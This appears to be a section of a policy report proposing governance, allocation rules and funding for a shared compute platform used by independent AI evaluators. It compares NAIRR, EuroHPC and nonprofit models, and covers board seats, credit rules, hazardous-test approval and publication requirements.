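The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the best example of control by public agencies. The NAIRR Task Force recommended that NSF host it without setting its direction, because a single agency would probably favour its own mission. Senior officials from several agencies would form a steering committee, and a non-government body would run daily operations. Boards for science, technology, ethics and users would advise that body. Each board would have six to eight members serving three-year terms.

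NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) keeps much of this structure. Federal agencies have seats on the steering committee. Companies that contribute resources give feedback through a partner forum, and users elect the chair and board of a separate user forum. The document doesn't mention either group voting on strategy.

This arrangement limits companies' influence but gives evaluators little control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with the most compute set the agenda for what people build and evaluate, and that public programmes in the United States and Europe are still far from being governed by their users. An agency also depends on politics and budgets. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, NSF official Ellen Zegura says the agency will be "priced out of" the very highest end of computing.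 NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025.

The consortium behind Europe's supercomputers, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, pools resources from the European Union, 32 countries and two private members, according to European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). Draft statutes from the Council of the EU (2021) let each participating country appoint a representative to the governing board, and let other eligible countries apply to join if they contribute. EuroHPC allocates the Union's share of computing time, which PRACE, a European supercomputing partnership, puts at 35% to 50% of each machine's capacity.

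A consortium can also be small. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster with machines in Graz and Krems. Researchers sign in through a national identity system, and the cluster's software handles requests, approvals and access to models. The software has an open licence, so an evaluation platform could reuse it.

The Center for AI Safety's cluster is an example of the third model, a nonprofit operator. A nonprofit can accept tests that a company might refuse, but outsiders have no formal say if it changes its priorities. The cluster is already much smaller than it was in 2025.

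| | Public agency | Consortium | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working example | NAIRR | EuroHPC | Center for AI Safety cluster |
| Who sets priorities | Federal agencies | A board that includes member governments | The nonprofit |
| Who cannot normally apply | Groups outside the United States | Groups outside the EU and associated countries | Projects unrelated to AI safety |
| Main risk | Changes in budgets or politics | Slow agreement between members | One donor or director changes course |

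Two bodies allocate time on the Dutch supercomputer Snellius. According to *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026), the national research council judges large requests, while SURF, which runs the machine, handles small ones. Ownership can also be separate from operation. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *2026 Archive* (2026) describes a Californian project that centralises expert operations while colleges own their hardware.

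A nonprofit operator with a board of member organisations seems best for evaluation. The operator could hire quickly and work across borders, and no single government or donor could redirect it. Kenya's institute would not normally qualify for NAIRR or EuroHPC time, but it could be a full member of such a platform.

### Seats and votes

On a nine-seat board, the groups that use the platform could elect four members, while universities that host machines appoint two, public bodies two and foundations one. The user groups would then hold the most seats but not a majority. Reserving at least one of their seats for a group from a lower-income country would address part of the problem that Adan and colleagues describe.

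Evaluators on the board have conflicts of interest too, since they will be deciding on compute for their own groups. Members should leave the room when the board discusses their own application or a dispute with a company that pays them. Many evaluators also use free tokens from developers. Excluding all of them from decisions about those developers might leave too few people to vote, so disclosure is probably enough when the amount of free tokens is small.

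Companies whose models the platform tests should not vote, even if they donate chips. This rule could exclude cloud providers such as Amazon, which also released the open-weight model Ergo. No donor should choose projects, see private tests or withdraw resources in the middle of an allocation.

The main objection to denying companies a vote is that they may give less. Corporate donations to NAIRR's pilot suggest that many will still contribute, but those companies were supporting general research and might give less to a platform that publishes their models' failures.

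A cap on each donor's share would also help. If the cap were a quarter of the $2.2 million annual budget, no company could give more than about $555,000. The platform's chips cost $757,000, so at least two sources would have to pay for them.

### Dividing the time

Groups can disagree about what a fair division is. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, interviewed seven British organisations that run or fund research computing and surveyed ten other people in the field. Respondents defined fairness as scientific merit, a share in proportion to funding, equal access, or support for national priorities.

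Merit review is the most careful way to allocate computing time, but it is slow. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that an allocation review can take 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists, assesses about 67 applications per round and judges the science separately from the computing plan. At EuroHPC, review takes four months for regular projects, according to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), so a model released when an evaluator applied would no longer be new by the time the review ended.

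The NAIRR Task Force proposed a faster route for requests of about $1,000, which staff would answer in less than two weeks. It also wanted managers to keep 5% to 10% of all resources for emergencies. That reserve is too small for an evaluation platform. Sixteen chips provide 140,160 GPU-hours a year, and testing one large model took 7,680 GPU-hours in the earlier example. If H100 and H200 hours count equally, a 5% reserve would not cover one such test, and a 10% reserve would cover fewer than two.

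Twelve releases a year would take about two thirds of the platform's time even if only one group tested each model. If ten groups did so separately, they would need more than six times its capacity. They would have to share the fine-tuned copies, and the board might divide the time roughly like this:

| Share of chip time | Purpose | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Tests of new models | The board approves standing quotas once a year | The same day |
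| 30% | Longer research, such as models with planted flaws | An outside panel reviews merit | Every quarter |
| 20% | Pilots and first-time users | Staff | Within a week |
| 10% | Incidents and other urgent work | The director, who reports to the board afterwards | Within hours |

The largest share would pay for about seven release tests, and research jobs would fill any time left free.

Larger awards can also be approved quickly. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small companies and startups up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval within four working days. A group that applied on Monday, 16 November would hear by that Friday, ten days before a 30 November deadline. EuroHPC handles these requests in the order they arrive. On a small platform, that rule would favour whichever group had staff free on release day, so quotas agreed in advance are fairer.

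Rules against wasting compute also need adjusting for evaluators. DiRAC's credits expire every quarter, and low use triggers a review. An evaluator saving credits to test a new model could lose them if the developer postponed the release by two weeks. The platform could let credits for release tests last all year, since research jobs would use the chips in the meantime.

Credits should also keep their value when the hardware changes. ACCESS, a US programme for sharing research computers, uses benchmarks to set exchange rates between machines. A platform could do the same when it replaces H200s with faster chips, so that a three-year allocation would still cover about the same amount of work.

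The scheduler's settings also affect who waits. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy cluster. When they tuned its priorities only for full use of the machines, the machines were 91.4% busy and the average wait was 1,059 minutes. When they tuned for equal treatment of accounts, the average wait fell to 960 minutes and the machines were 91.1% busy. The simulated jobs resembled those on an American university cluster, so the effects on evaluation jobs may differ in size. The board should still choose and publish the settings rather than leave them to an engineer.

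### Hazardous tests and publication

Wide participation is hardest to combine with safety in the hazardous tier, because each additional person with access adds a chance of a configuration mistake or a stolen password. AISI's incident also showed that a well-funded, expert institute can make mistakes, so the platform should not treat size or reputation as proof of competence.

A small safety panel could approve each hazardous project and the people who run it, separately from the panel that judges merit. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends accreditation for evaluators more generally. Adan and colleagues warn that organisations with plenty of infrastructure have written most of the minimum standards so far, and that their assumptions may not hold elsewhere. Accreditation should therefore test whether a person can, for example, set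 up an isolated network and stop a run, instead of requiring previous access to a large cluster.

A group without accredited staff could still design a hazardous test and lead its scoring, while someone from another group runs it. This would put the first group in much the same position as Kenya in the joint tests. That group should be able to read the run records and ask for a repeat. To keep this arrangement temporary, the platform could offer training, promise a decision on accreditation within a month and publish how many applicants it rejects.

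The board should not have to approve each urgent decision. If members had five working days to comment on every release test, consultation would use up half of a two-week testing window. It would be better for members to vote on the rules once a year and for staff to apply them, with appeals afterwards. Any staff member on duty should be able to stop a run immediately, but only the safety panel should allow a hazardous run to restart.

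Publication rules should cover the platform as well as its users. The NAIRR pilot already lists its awards, lead researchers and project summaries. An evaluation platform could also list the amount of compute, the donors, the number of refusals and the reasons for closing any account. By contrast, Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial access programmes used by the African projects publishes its rules on what researchers may publish.

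Groups that use the platform should have to report every completed evaluation, including those that found nothing, within a fixed period such as 90 days. Otherwise, if ten groups test a model, only the one with a dramatic result might publish. Reuel and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to collect third-party results, and the platform could contribute its records. The safety panel could delay publication of dangerous details, such as a working attack, but neither the panel nor the board should be able to change an evaluation's conclusions.

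### Who pays after the first grant?

None of the twelve African projects combined dedicated compute, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but public records show no dedicated compute. Adan and colleagues conclude that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but are a poor way to maintain the ability to test new models.

Public funders often pay for coordination and leave the hardware to others, as NSF does with the NAIRR operations centre. The centre faces a review after 24 months, and renewal depends on its performance and the available money. NSF will also pay for coordination and training at up to ten regional AI hubs, while states, universities, philanthropies and companies pool resources for the computing.

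EuroHPC offers more lasting help with hardware. Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI* reports that the EU can cover up to half the purchase price and half the operating costs of AI supercomputers. Help with operating costs matters because even free hardware is expensive to run. DiRAC spends about £2 million of its £5.5 million annual operating budget on electricity.

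Members cannot pay for the platform by themselves. Splitting its $2.2 million budget equally among ten groups would cost each about $222,000 a year, more than many small nonprofits could afford. If each paid $20,000 instead, the fees would cover 9% of the budget. The NAIRR Task Force would charge users only for resources beyond a free base level, which seems a better rule for small groups. Members could also contribute work or equipment, as partners in the computing grid for CERN's particle physics experiments do when they pledge resources.

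An endowment would offer the most security. At a 4% annual payout, it would need about $56 million to cover the budget, which is less than donors recently committed to METR. A donor might reasonably prefer to give that money directly to evaluators, especially while nobody knows whether they would use the platform.

The platform could more realistically start with three funders that contribute equal shares through grants ending in different years. If one left, the platform would still have about $1.48 million. Staff, storage and sandboxes would cost $1.16 million, leaving about $320,000 for chips and tokens, which normally cost more than $1 million. The platform would have to give up most of its chips, but it could keep its staff and records while it looked for a new funder.
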